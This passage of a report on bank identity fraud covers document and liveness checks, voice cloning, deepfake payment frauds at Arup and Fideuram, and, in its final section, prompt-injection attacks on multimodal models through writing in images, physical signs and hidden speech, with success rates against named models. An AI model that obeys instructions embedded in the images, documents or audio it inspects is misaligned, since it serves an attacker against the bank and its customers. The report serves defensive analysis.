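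A bank can sometimes catch a false date of birth by checking the document's details against the issuer's records, even if it hasn't detected the edit. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists this check among the defences against falsified documents. The check won't expose a passport that carries the real owner's details and someone else's portrait unless the issuer also supplies the photo.

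### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The most useful public comparison of commercial systems is the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security organised at a test facility in Maryland. It tested face comparison, document inspection and liveness in separate tracks. For each measure, the organisers set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. They published the results without the vendors' names, though several vendors have since identified themselves.

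The systems did best at face comparison. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of 16 systems met every threshold and 5 met every goal. However, the median system wrongly matched people of similar demographics 11 times as often as random pairs, and only 7 of the 16 had acceptable error rates for similar people. That rate matters more to a bank than the rate for random pairs, because a fraudster with several stolen passports will probably choose the one whose photo looks most like them.

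The document track had seven entrants. Microblink, one of them, says the test used more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, along with thousands of fraudulent ones. Five of the seven accepted too many forgeries to meet the test's threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One unnamed system rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so a forgery was more than three times as likely to pass as a genuine document.

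In the liveness track, three of the six active systems kept accepted attacks within the threshold, but only one of the 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Paravision made that passive system, and its product chief said passive liveness was no longer the weaker option. This may be true of Paravision's system, but the other 11 results don't support it for passive systems in general.

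The next table applies the error rates of five named systems to the hypothetical bank's 500 attackers and 99,500 genuine applicants. The document figures come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Attacks through | Genuine people refused | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
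| Microblink, documents | 0.88% | 3.15% | 4 | 3,134 | 14% |
| Incode, documents | 13.79% | 0.6% | 69 | 597 | 42% |
| Identy.io, active liveness | 0% | 6% | 0 | 5,970 | 8% |
| Idemia, active liveness | 3.3% | 4.8% | about 17 | 4,776 | 9% |
| Paravision, passive liveness | 1.7% | under 0.5% | about 9 | under 498 | about 50% or more |

Incode's alarms would be correct three times as often as Microblink's, so employees who review them might well prefer Incode, although it would miss about 16 times as many forgeries. Such comparisons are valid only within a track, because detecting forged cards and detecting fake faces are different tasks. Vendors with poor results have little reason to identify themselves, so the named systems look better than the field as a whole. The liveness track tested presentation attacks, so a bank can't use its results to estimate how well any of these systems resists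 capture injection.

Low light can also make liveness systems reject genuine users. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on 634 volunteers using three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. The number that stayed below 3% fell to four when an app took the picture automatically, and to one in low light. One system rejected almost nobody in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung.

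The researchers' statistical model predicts that a system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office lighting would, on average, reject 5.4% in low light. At the hypothetical bank, the number of genuine users rejected would rise from about 1,400 to 5,400. The bank could loosen the threshold to reduce complaints, but more attacks would probably get through. Asking for a better-lit photograph helps genuine users and makes a forged document's flaws easier to see.

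### What NIST asks for

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set numerical limits for parts of this process. NIST wrote the guidelines for US government services, but banks can adopt them voluntarily. Face comparison may match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. Document inspection may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Remote face checks must accept fewer than 7% of presentation attacks by impostors.

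Together, these limits protect a bank less than they seem to, because an attacker can choose which check to face. A system at the document limit would let 50 of the 500 attackers through if they all used forged documents with their own photos, and up to 34 could get through if they all used stolen documents and fake faces. But genuine applicants have to pass every check. At the limits for documents and face comparison, the bank would refuse almost 11% of them, or about 10,800 people, before counting liveness failures.

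For forged media and capture injection, NIST sets requirements without a pass mark. A provider of remote identity proofing must:

- use technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the images, such as detecting virtual cameras, device emulators and phones whose built-in restrictions the user has removed
- analyse all submitted images and video for signs of manipulation, and test any automated analysis on both forged and genuine media
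- record which kinds of forgery it tested and how many it missed, and give the results on request to the organisations that rely on its checks
- send the data only over authenticated, protected channels

NIST recommends but does not require that providers authenticate the camera or obtain device attestation, a signed statement about the condition of the phone. It also recommends checking for signatures of known deepfake tools and having people review automated decisions. When an employee conducts the check by video, they must ask the applicant to do something unpredictable, such as passing an object in front of their face.

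The guidelines acknowledge that live document capture and liveness checks cannot stop every attack of this kind. There is no maximum miss rate for injected media, so a provider could meet the requirements with a weak detector as long as it tested the detector and documented the results. A bank choosing a supplier should ask to see the test results.

Evaluators can now also test resistance to capture injection separately from liveness. iProov (2026) describes CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, as the benchmark for such tests and says that an international standard, ISO 25456, is in development. A certificate for liveness alone may cover only attacks that use masks, photographs and screens.

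### Attestation, media analysis and chips

Device attestation relies on a secret key in the phone's protected hardware. When the owner starts the identity check, the bank sends a random number. The phone uses the key to sign this number together with a report on its condition, such as whether the operating system is unaltered and the banking app is genuine. The bank verifies the signature, and the fresh number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Sensor authentication aims to establish only that the images came from a particular camera.

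Both make it harder to replace the camera's signal, but an unaltered phone can still photograph a forged card. Attestation therefore pushes attackers back towards presentation attacks, against which defences in the Rally were very uneven. Some genuine applicants can't complete attestation because they have old phones or only a laptop. If the bank refuses them, it loses customers, and if it lets them skip attestation, attackers can claim to have the same problem.

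Media analysis searches the image itself for mismatched noise, blended edges, inconsistent compression or badly formed characters, so it doesn't depend on the applicant's device. Das and colleagues made 200 attempts to generate text for identity documents, and the characters were correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. Badly formed characters could therefore expose a forged Bengali card, but they are much less likely to expose a forged British licence. Some image generators also add a watermark or a record of the image's origin. Das and colleagues warn that forgers can remove these marks and that converting the file can erase them by accident, so an image without them may still be synthetic.

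Media analysis can also miss fraud that doesn't resemble its training data. Das and colleagues describe a study of 20,448 Canadian identity documents in which a new method grouped similar images and uncovered 276 cases of fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. The 276 cases include only fraud that the new method found, so they don't show what share of all fraud the existing detectors missed.

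A bank can check the data on a passport's chip instead of judging a picture of the document. The chip holds the owner's details and portrait with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone with a suitable reader sends this data to the bank, which checks the signature. Changing even one letter of the name makes the signature invalid. If the signature is valid, the bank can compare the selfie with the signed portrait instead of the printed one, so pasting a new photo onto the page no longer helps a forger.

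The signature shows that the data is authentic, but it doesn't identify the person holding the phone. A thief with the real passport also has its chip, and Das and colleagues warn that an attacker can relay messages between a bank's reader and a genuine chip elsewhere. The bank therefore needs the face comparison, the liveness check and protection against capture injection as well. Many driving licences have no chip, and if the bank accepts a photograph of one instead, a forger can choose that option to avoid the chip check.

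## How do cloned voices and fake video calls get payments approved?

A fraudster can use a cloned voice to fool either voice-matching software or a person. When the joinery firm's owner phones the bank, software may compare the owner's speech with a stored sample, and a clone that fools the software defeats the bank's authentication. When someone who sounds like the timber merchant phones the owner, the owner has only memory to go on and, if fooled, authorises a payment to a thief.

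### From speech to a score

In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) divide voice authentication into three stages. Developers first train a neural network on recordings of many people to learn the features that distinguish speakers. When a customer enrols, the network turns a few samples of their speech into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint, which the bank stores. On later calls, the network makes a new list from the caller's speech. A program then scores how similar the two lists are, often with the cosine formula that Chan and Chan used for security answers, and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

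Developers often choose the threshold by measuring how often one person's speech passes as another's. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set theirs so that this happened once in 10,000 attempts. But that rate describes people speaking in their own voices. Cloning software tries to reproduce the features that make a speaker recognisable, many of which the network also measures.

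Hong and colleagues trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. Clones from the three systems passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Because these ranges overlap, a threshold high enough to stop most of the best clones would also reject many genuine customers.

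The paper calls the system it tested commercial, but it describes a research model that the team trained on a public dataset. A bank's product might do better or worse. Many customers also don't have 20 minutes of clear speech online, although a chief executive who gives interviews probably does. Journalists at Vice and The Wall Street Journal did get past real banks' voice checks with cloned voices in 2023, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

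### Detecting synthetic speech

A spoofing detector is a separate program that estimates whether a person or a speech generator produced the audio, regardless of whose voice it resembles. Researchers usually report its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine speech it rejects. A perfect detector scores 0%, and random guessing scores about 50%.

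The detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three systems in its training data. The rate rose to 24.84% on speech from eight other generators. A bank using a detector with that error rate would challenge about a quarter of its genuine callers and miss about a quarter of the fakes. The second test used only 326 clips, so the exact figure is uncertain.

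In a larger test with similar results, *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) ran eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent generators. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and four of the eight had rates of 47% or higher. Vendors that frequently retrain their products may do better, but they also have to keep up with new generators.

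Synthetic speech is harder to detect on calls because phone networks compress speech and conferencing apps also suppress noise and echo, which can erase the small traces that detectors look for. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) measures how compression affects two simple detectors. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent genuine and synthetic speech through seven platforms, including Zoom and WeChat, and recorded the received audio.

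| Detector | Equal error rate before transmission or compression | Equal error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 36 acoustic measurements | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 4 acoustic measurements | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on original audio only | 5.42% | 13.79% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on matched original and transmitted audio | 4.84% | 6.77% |

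The detector with four measurements lost less accuracy, but largely because it was less accurate to begin with. Training on matched recordings was more useful, as it halved the error rate on transmitted speech (last row). When Xue and colleagues instead trained the same type of detector on eight older public datasets, its average error rate on transmitted speech was between 34% and 49%. A bank should therefore ask a supplier how accurate its detector is and whether it was trained on phone calls.

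Sharma and Wang also reduced the fakes to 8 kHz, the sampling rate of a traditional phone line, and the best detector's error rate rose only from 26.7% to 29.5%. However, they left the genuine speech clean, whereas a bank's genuine customers are on phone lines too. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two low-bitrate compression methods mainly caused detectors to mistake genuine speech for fake. Those methods use neural networks and differ from ordinary telephone compression, but the result is a reason to test for this error as well as for missed fakes.

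Banks have little public data for comparing commercial deepfake detectors on phone audio. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's account of a test that the company Podonos ran, describes two telephone versions of the test's 4,524 clips. As of November, Podonos had not published results for the telephone versions.

### Which banks still use voice login?

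In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. American Banker reported that banks were responding by adding deepfake detection and combining voice with a PIN or security question. Its article didn't name any bank that had dropped voice login.

Several financial institutions have kept or introduced voice authentication. In KQED's *why does my bank want my voice to login*, Wells Fargo said that a voiceprint alone does not give access to an account. *DRN 6253088*, a decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service on a customer's complaint, notes that Halifax can use voice recognition to verify callers. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* invites the Irish bank's customers to say "My Voice is my Password" instead of answering security questions. In the United States, Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU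 to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* announced that Voice ID would similarly replace security questions from the start of 2026.

If a bank requires both a PIN and a voice check, a fraudster with a cloned voice still needs the PIN. Replacing security questions with a voice check swaps one weak test for another. The risk also depends on what the caller can do after passing the check, since registering a new phone is much more dangerous than hearing a balance.

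### Can people hear the difference?

Training and experience don't reliably help people recognise a clone. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners on speech from an older generator and a modern one. Together, they detected 94% of the older fakes in English but only 65% of the modern ones. In Czech, the language of their casework, detection fell from 84% to 63%.

On the Czech recordings, the two examiners made opposite errors, which the averages don't show. One recognised all the genuine speech but missed most of the modern fakes, while the other caught every modern fake but labelled most of the genuine speech synthetic. Neither was highly certain of any wrong answer. Two people are too few to represent the profession, but an employee on a call has less time than they did and may not suspect that anything is wrong.

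The caller's story can matter more than how the voice sounds. *SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a detector for phone networks, cites a study in which people complied with AI-generated voices more than 36% of the time in emotionally charged scenarios. It also cites research in which training did little to help people spot cloned speech.

### The video call at Arup

Kamel and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which fraudsters cloned a German chief executive's voice and persuaded an executive at a British energy company to transfer €220,000. In early 2024, Arup, a British engineering company, lost about $25 million in Hong Kong to fraudsters who faked a whole meeting.

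Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which recounts the Hong Kong case alongside a newer one, says the employee was suspicious of an initial message about a confidential transaction. The employee then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request. Other executives seemed to be on the call too, with the faces and voices of real colleagues, but they were all deepfakes.

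The employee then made the transfer, so the fraudsters didn't have to get past the bank's login. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the money was beyond recovery by the time anyone noticed. It gives the loss as 25 million Hong Kong dollars ($3.2 million), but the CNN report it cites has $25 million in its headline.

The employee was right to doubt the message and probably thought a video call was a good way to check it. Seeing several familiar faces did not independently confirm the request, because the fraudsters had arranged the call. The payment should have required a check with the chief financial officer through contact details that Arup already held.

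### €95 million from Fideuram

Two years later, a similar fraud succeeded at a bank. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. According to Il Post, the sender asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from making them itself.

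The chairman then received a call from someone who sounded like a senior lawyer he knew personally. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details. The chairman asked Fideuram's finance director to start the transfers, and €95 million went abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Il Post notes that the amount was normal for this kind of deal, so a check for unusual sums might not have stopped the transfers.

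Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) attributes its account to two people familiar with the matter, who said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which helped recover about €53 million. Another €36 million was still missing in September. These figures leave about €6 million unexplained. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* (2026) puts the loss at €39.5 million.

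The message, the call and the emails seemed to confirm one another, but all three came from the fraudsters. The order also passed through two senior people, the chairman and the finance director, but neither Reuters nor Il Post describes the finance director checking it with Intesa. If the finance director relied on the chairman's word, deceiving the chairman was enough to get both to act, and the probability of B given A in the earlier formula was close to 1.

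### One employee can replace every factor

Account recovery by phone carries the same risk as recovery by selfie. A caller who sounds like the joinery firm's owner may persuade a call-centre employee to reset the password and register a new phone. The bank will then log two valid factors for every payment the fraudster makes.

Stronger login technology doesn't stop a fraudster who can persuade an employee to replace a customer's credentials. Call centre staff can't refuse everyone who fails the normal checks, because part of their job is to help genuine customers who have lost their credentials, and they regularly hear from them. A fraudster who reaches a careful employee can hang up and try another, who won't know about the first attempt unless the bank has recorded it where they will see it.

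Fraudsters commonly changed payment details by phone before cloned voices became a major concern. The Social Security Administration's *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) says that about 40% of fraud involving the direct deposit of US benefits is associated with calls to the agency to change bank details. It concludes that asking identifying questions by phone is no longer enough. The figure doesn't show how many callers used synthetic voices. Many probably didn't need to, because the agency identified callers by what they knew.

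Fraudsters also phone customers while posing as the bank. In testimony to the US Senate for the American Bankers Association, Benda (2026) describes callers who ask customers for an authentication code or persuade them to approve a login. The bank's real number may appear on the customer's screen. Benda cites a survey in which two large banks reported that 40% of calls that appeared to come from their numbers were fake. The 14 banks surveyed identified an average of 26,196 bank-impersonation scams each in 2025, up 150% in a year. The average includes scams whether or not they used AI.

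### Call back on a number already on file

The cheapest defence is to end the call and ring the person on a number that the company or bank held before the request arrived. This works even if nobody can recognise a clone, because it depends on reaching the right phone. At Arup, a call to the finance chief's known number would probably have exposed the fraud. The joinery firm can use the same defence by ringing the timber merchant on the number from an old, paid invoice whenever a new invoice has different bank details.

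A call-back takes a few minutes of staff time and sometimes delays an urgent payment until someone answers. Limiting call-backs to new payees, changed bank details and large transfers keeps the number manageable. Some executives will resent them, so the company has to make clear that nobody can waive the rule, not even the person who seems to be calling.

A callback check fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, or treats an incoming call as confirmation because the display shows a familiar name. It also fails if the fraudster has already changed the number on file or taken control of the phone line. Banks should therefore treat a recently changed number as unconfirmed and send a notice of the change to the old number.

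Account recovery is the hardest case, because a customer who has really lost a phone can't answer it. A bank could require a branch visit, or it could impose a waiting period and send warnings to the customer's other contact details. Genuine customers would then have to travel or go without full access to their accounts, perhaps for days.

### A second approver, and time to use one

Requiring a second person to approve payments takes more staff time than a call-back, because someone has to review every payment above a set limit. The owner of a three-person firm may not have anyone suitable to ask. Raising the limit saves time, but fraudsters who learn the limit can keep their requests below it.

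A second approver adds little protection unless they check the request separately, without relying on the same forged email, the same fake meeting or the first approver's account. At Fideuram, a useful second approval would have required contacting Intesa or the law firm directly before the money left. It would be harder for one deception to fool both approvers if they confirmed different facts, such as the reason for the payment and the owner of the receiving account.

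Jagtiani and colleagues argue for delaying risky payments so that people have time to check them. They cite reports of executive impersonation in which the transfer began within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, and a survey in which 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023. Delays inconvenience people making genuine payments, and a delay helps only if someone uses the time to contact the supposed sender. It can also fail when the victim still believes the story and assures the bank that the payment is legitimate.

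### What an audio alarm is good for

Audio detection requires little effort from callers, but its false alarms create work for staff. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them using a cloned voice, and its detector matches the 6.77% error rate that Xue and colleagues achieved on transmitted speech. The detector would catch about nine of the clones but also flag about 676 genuine callers, so only about 1 in 74 flagged calls would involve a cloned voice.

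It could be reasonable for the bank to ask callers the detector flags for another proof of identity, especially if it acts on an alarm only when the caller wants to change a phone number or move money. Hanging up on all of them would go too far. The bank should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of identity, because a new voice generator may get past the detector, and the detector isn't designed to catch a fraudster speaking in their own voice.

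The detector also has to be on the line the fraudster uses. A detector in Fideuram's call centre would not normally have screened a call to the chairman, and no audio detector could have checked the WhatsApp message that started the fraud.

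## Can a photo, document or recording carry instructions to the model that checks it?

A conventional face matcher only compares two faces and returns a score, so a fraudster can fool it but can't give it instructions. A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images or sound. An encoder converts patches of a picture into vectors, which are placed in the same sequence as the words of the task. If the picture contains writing, the model can usually read it. A photograph can therefore carry an instruction to the model much as an invoice can carry one to the joinery firm's software, and a model that accepts sound can receive one as speech.

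The risk to a bank depends on how much of the checking it hands to such models.

### Multimodal models as identity inspectors

Researchers have proposed multimodal models mainly for checking faces. The simplest method is to show a model a photo and ask whether it is real. In *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025), several general-purpose models answered that question without training for the task.

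Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared five ways of detecting presentation attacks and morphs, which are portraits that blend two people so that either can pass as the owner:

- asking the model for a score from 0 to 1
- training a small classifier on the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no"
- fine-tuning the model on questions and answers about faces
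- discarding the language part and training a classifier on the image encoder's output
- fine-tuning the image encoder itself

If a detector keeps the language model, text in the image can influence its result. A detector that uses only the image encoder has no component that follows instructions. Text can still confuse the encoder, but the attacker has to mislead a classifier rather than tell a model what to answer. The fine-tuned language models beat earlier detectors on unfamiliar datasets, and the fine-tuned encoders also did well, so a bank may not need the language model for good detection.

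The language part can explain a verdict, which would help an employee reviewing a refused applicant. However, *Beyond Generation* (2026), which tested such models on faces from seven image generators, describes their classifications as unpredictable.

General-purpose models are also candidates for inspecting documents, and made up four of the nine detectors that Das and colleagues tried on identity cards. The published tests on voices cover agents that ask callers security questions, not language models that compare voiceprints. None of these works names a bank that lets a multimodal model decide alone whether an applicant is genuine. A bank would have to ask its suppliers whether their products contain such a model.

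### Writing on a picture under inspection

In the test closest to an identity check, models had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, added text or a logo to each image and measured how often the verdict changed. They counted only images that the model had judged correctly beforehand, and used two unrelated words as a control. The table gives the results for 1,250 fakes when the added text was an instruction to call them real.

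| Model | Fakes caught with no added text | Caught fakes that then passed: unrelated words | Caught fakes that then passed: text giving a verdict | Share of all fakes still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy-xDetector (specialist) | 80.9% | 21.5% | 77.5% | about 18% |
| Veritas++ (specialist) | 40.4% | 25.4% | 78.6% | about 9% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning first | 53.0% | 14.6% | 82.2% | about 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 3.9% | 57.8% | about 21% |
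| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.8% | 6.9% | 40.2% | about 25% |

The last column is calculated from the others and assumes that adding the text never led a model to catch a fake it had previously missed. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were less affected by the text than the specialist detectors were, but they missed more than half of the fakes even without it.

Unrelated words changed few of the commercial models' verdicts, so the meaning of the text caused most of the changes. Lee and colleagues also added captions giving the correct verdict to fakes that Ivy-xDetector had missed. The detector then corrected 48% of its mistakes, compared with 2% when the captions were unrelated words. It relied on the caption whether the caption was true or false.

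Using a more capable model may not solve the problem. In 42 of 48 comparisons, a model was easier to mislead when it reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. Larger versions of one open model were more accurate on clean images but generally easier to mislead.

Text could also make a model change its verdict on a genuine image from "real" to "fake". The most effective version did this for 80% of the genuine images that GPT-5.4 had judged real and 97% of those that Sonnet 5 had. This would not help a fraudster open an account, and a saboteur would first need a way to alter honest customers' photos.

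These were general pictures, not selfies or identity cards. Lee and colleagues cite one earlier test on faces, in which a similar attack on GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time. That test covered one older model and one kind of text, so it doesn't establish that faces are harder to attack.

### Photographs that redirect the model

An attacker can change "fake" to "real" without changing the model's task, or can replace the task with a different one. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4V's task 15.8% of the time. They found that the attack needed a model that was good at both reading text in pictures and following instructions, and developers have since improved both abilities.

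Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, had higher success rates against GPT-4-turbo, another old model. Plainly visible text worked 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording, and text blended into the background worked up to 64% of the time. But they gave the model only the picture, so the injected text had no other request to override.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Repeat-After-Me*. The user made a genuine, unrelated request, and the attacker controlled only the image. The attack succeeded only if the model produced the exact tool call the attacker had chosen or revealed private information. Earlier methods succeeded at most 18% of the time on commercial models. The new method, which adapts the attack to the model's responses, got GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce the tool call at least 47% of the time.

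An attacker could misuse the transfer tool of a banking assistant that accepts photos of bills and can start payments, but a document reader that can only fill in fields has no such tool. The adaptive method depends on seeing the model's answers, so a check that returns only a pass or a fail should give an attacker less information.

An attacker can also put instructions on a physical object, such as a sign, without editing an image file. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on ten models in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. The models had to navigate, plan and answer questions about a scene. The attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulation, and more than 80% of the time on a ground vehicle with a camera, despite changes in distance and lighting.

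In an identity check, a sign with written instructions would reach the model through a real camera, as in a presentation attack. Device attestation could correctly report an unaltered phone, and a conventional liveness check could correctly report a live person, but neither control checks for instructions.

### The same document as text and as a picture

Converting a document into page images before a model reads it is one proposed defence against prompt injection. It also removes text that a PDF contains but doesn't display. In a November study, *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection this conversion gives.

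Researchers inserted the same instructions into text and image versions of 191 English sources, each with a question to answer. The system prompt told the models to treat the source as untrusted. The instructions were to add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. Each table cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded in text, then in images.

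| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

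Of the three instructions, replacing the answer is the closest to making a document reader return a false name or verdict. Using page images nearly eliminated replacement in five models, but Qwen still complied 78% of the time. Gemini resisted replacement in images but often added the marker or changed the format. A bank that looked only at an average would miss both problems.

The protection also depended on how the page looked. Enlarging the type and increasing the resolution each raised Qwen's compliance with replacement instructions by more than 25 percentage points. The effect of resolution creates a conflict for identity checks, because banks want sharp photographs to detect forgeries.

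Repeated attempts helped the attacker too. In a separate test, the attacker could try up to eight versions of an instruction to add a marker. This shrank the gap between text and image attacks on Qwen from 37 points to 3. GPT-5-nano remained harder to attack through images than through text in every comparison.

An attack can fail even when the model can read the words. Gemini could transcribe and correctly identify more than 90% of the image instructions to add a marker or change the format, but it obeyed only 38% and 58% of them, respectively, in that test. GPT-5-nano could transcribe and identify more than half and obeyed none.

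The finding about transcription matters most to banks. Qwen followed about 1% of the marker and format instructions when it received the page as an image, but 42% when software first transcribed the page and gave it the text, despite errors in the transcript. Many document checks begin by extracting the text from a photograph. A bank that then passes this text to a language model may lose the protection that the image provided.

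### Disturbing a model is easier than directing it

The experiments so far used words that a model could read. An attacker can also change how the model interprets an image by making small pixel changes that look like faint noise to a person. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that reported success rates for such attacks often fail to separate whether the model's answer changed from whether it contained what the attacker wanted.

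The study measured how often altering a picture disturbed a model's answer and how often it inserted the attacker's chosen phrase. It compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with one answer in each pair to a clean picture and the other to an altered version. The changes disturbed 66.4% of the answers. Only 50 answers (0.756%) contained anything related to the phrase, and two of those contained it word for word or nearly so. One model, BLIP-2, accounted for a third of the pairs and showed no disturbance, while the other three changed their answers at least 99% of the time.

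The low figure should give a bank only limited comfort, because the few successes clustered on pictures that looked like screenshots or documents, which are what a document reader receives. The attackers were also aiming for specific phrases, which are much harder to produce than a verdict. If a model chooses each word fragment from 100,000 possibilities, a ten-fragment phrase is one of 10^50 possible answers, whereas a pass-or-fail check has only two. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why invisible attacks that work on simple classifiers often fail to direct language models.

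The harm from a garbled answer depends on what the bank's software does next. If the software sends garbled answers to an employee, the attack wastes some staff time. If it treats them as "no problem found", the fraudster passes the check without having to get the model to follow any instructions.

An invisible attack may also be able to control the model's output exactly. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that aims to do this.

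### Instructions in sound

Some voice agents transcribe the caller's words and pass the text to a language model, so a spoken injection becomes a text injection. Others use a speech-to-speech model, which receives the audio itself, including background sounds.

A fraudster who phones the bank can speak to the agent openly, so hidden speech matters more when an honest customer is talking and somebody nearby wants the agent to do something else. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested 11 audio models with spoken commands that overlapped the user's speech. They disguised the commands in ten ways to make them hard for people to hear or understand.

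On average, the models followed the hidden command 49% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time. The models ran in a sandbox that recorded their tool calls, so no real money or data was at risk. The attacks also reduced how often the models completed the user's own request, from 76% to 25%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack. Some of its resistance may be due to poor comprehension. A bank comparing voice agents should therefore measure both how often they obey attackers and how well they serve honest callers.

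The same team built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks the request if the second voice belongs to someone else and says something meaningful. It cut the success rate of the most effective disguise from 82% to 34%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a meeting room where several people were talking. A customer calling from a busy office might therefore often have to repeat or confirm a request. The defence also works less well if the attacker clones the user's voice.

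In a video identity interview, an attacker can manipulate both sound and picture. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added misleading speech and on-screen text to videos, then tested models on them. When asked what the videos showed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the attacker's answer 24% of the time with speech alone, 50% with text alone, and 83% when both gave the same false answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer less than 3% of the time, whether speech and text were used separately or together.

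Gemini 3.7 Flash did much worse on a multiple-choice benchmark in which the added speech stated one of the wrong options. It chose that option 43% of the time, up from 10% without the speech. A pass-or-fail identity check may be more like a multiple-choice question than an open question about a video.

Hiding the speech from people made it less effective. In a study with 16 listeners, the quietest version went unnoticed in 77% of ratings, but it raised the success rate against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only from 18% to 22%. Speech that everyone noticed raised the rate to 55%. An automated interview may have no employee listening, though, so the speech may not need to be hidden.

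Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested content moderation, in which a model decides whether a video is harmful. One spoken sentence reduced the share of harmful videos that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged from 26% to 8%. Training the model on videos with misleading speech gave modest protection, reducing attack success on the multiple-choice benchmark from 61% to 52%.

### A simulated bank call centre

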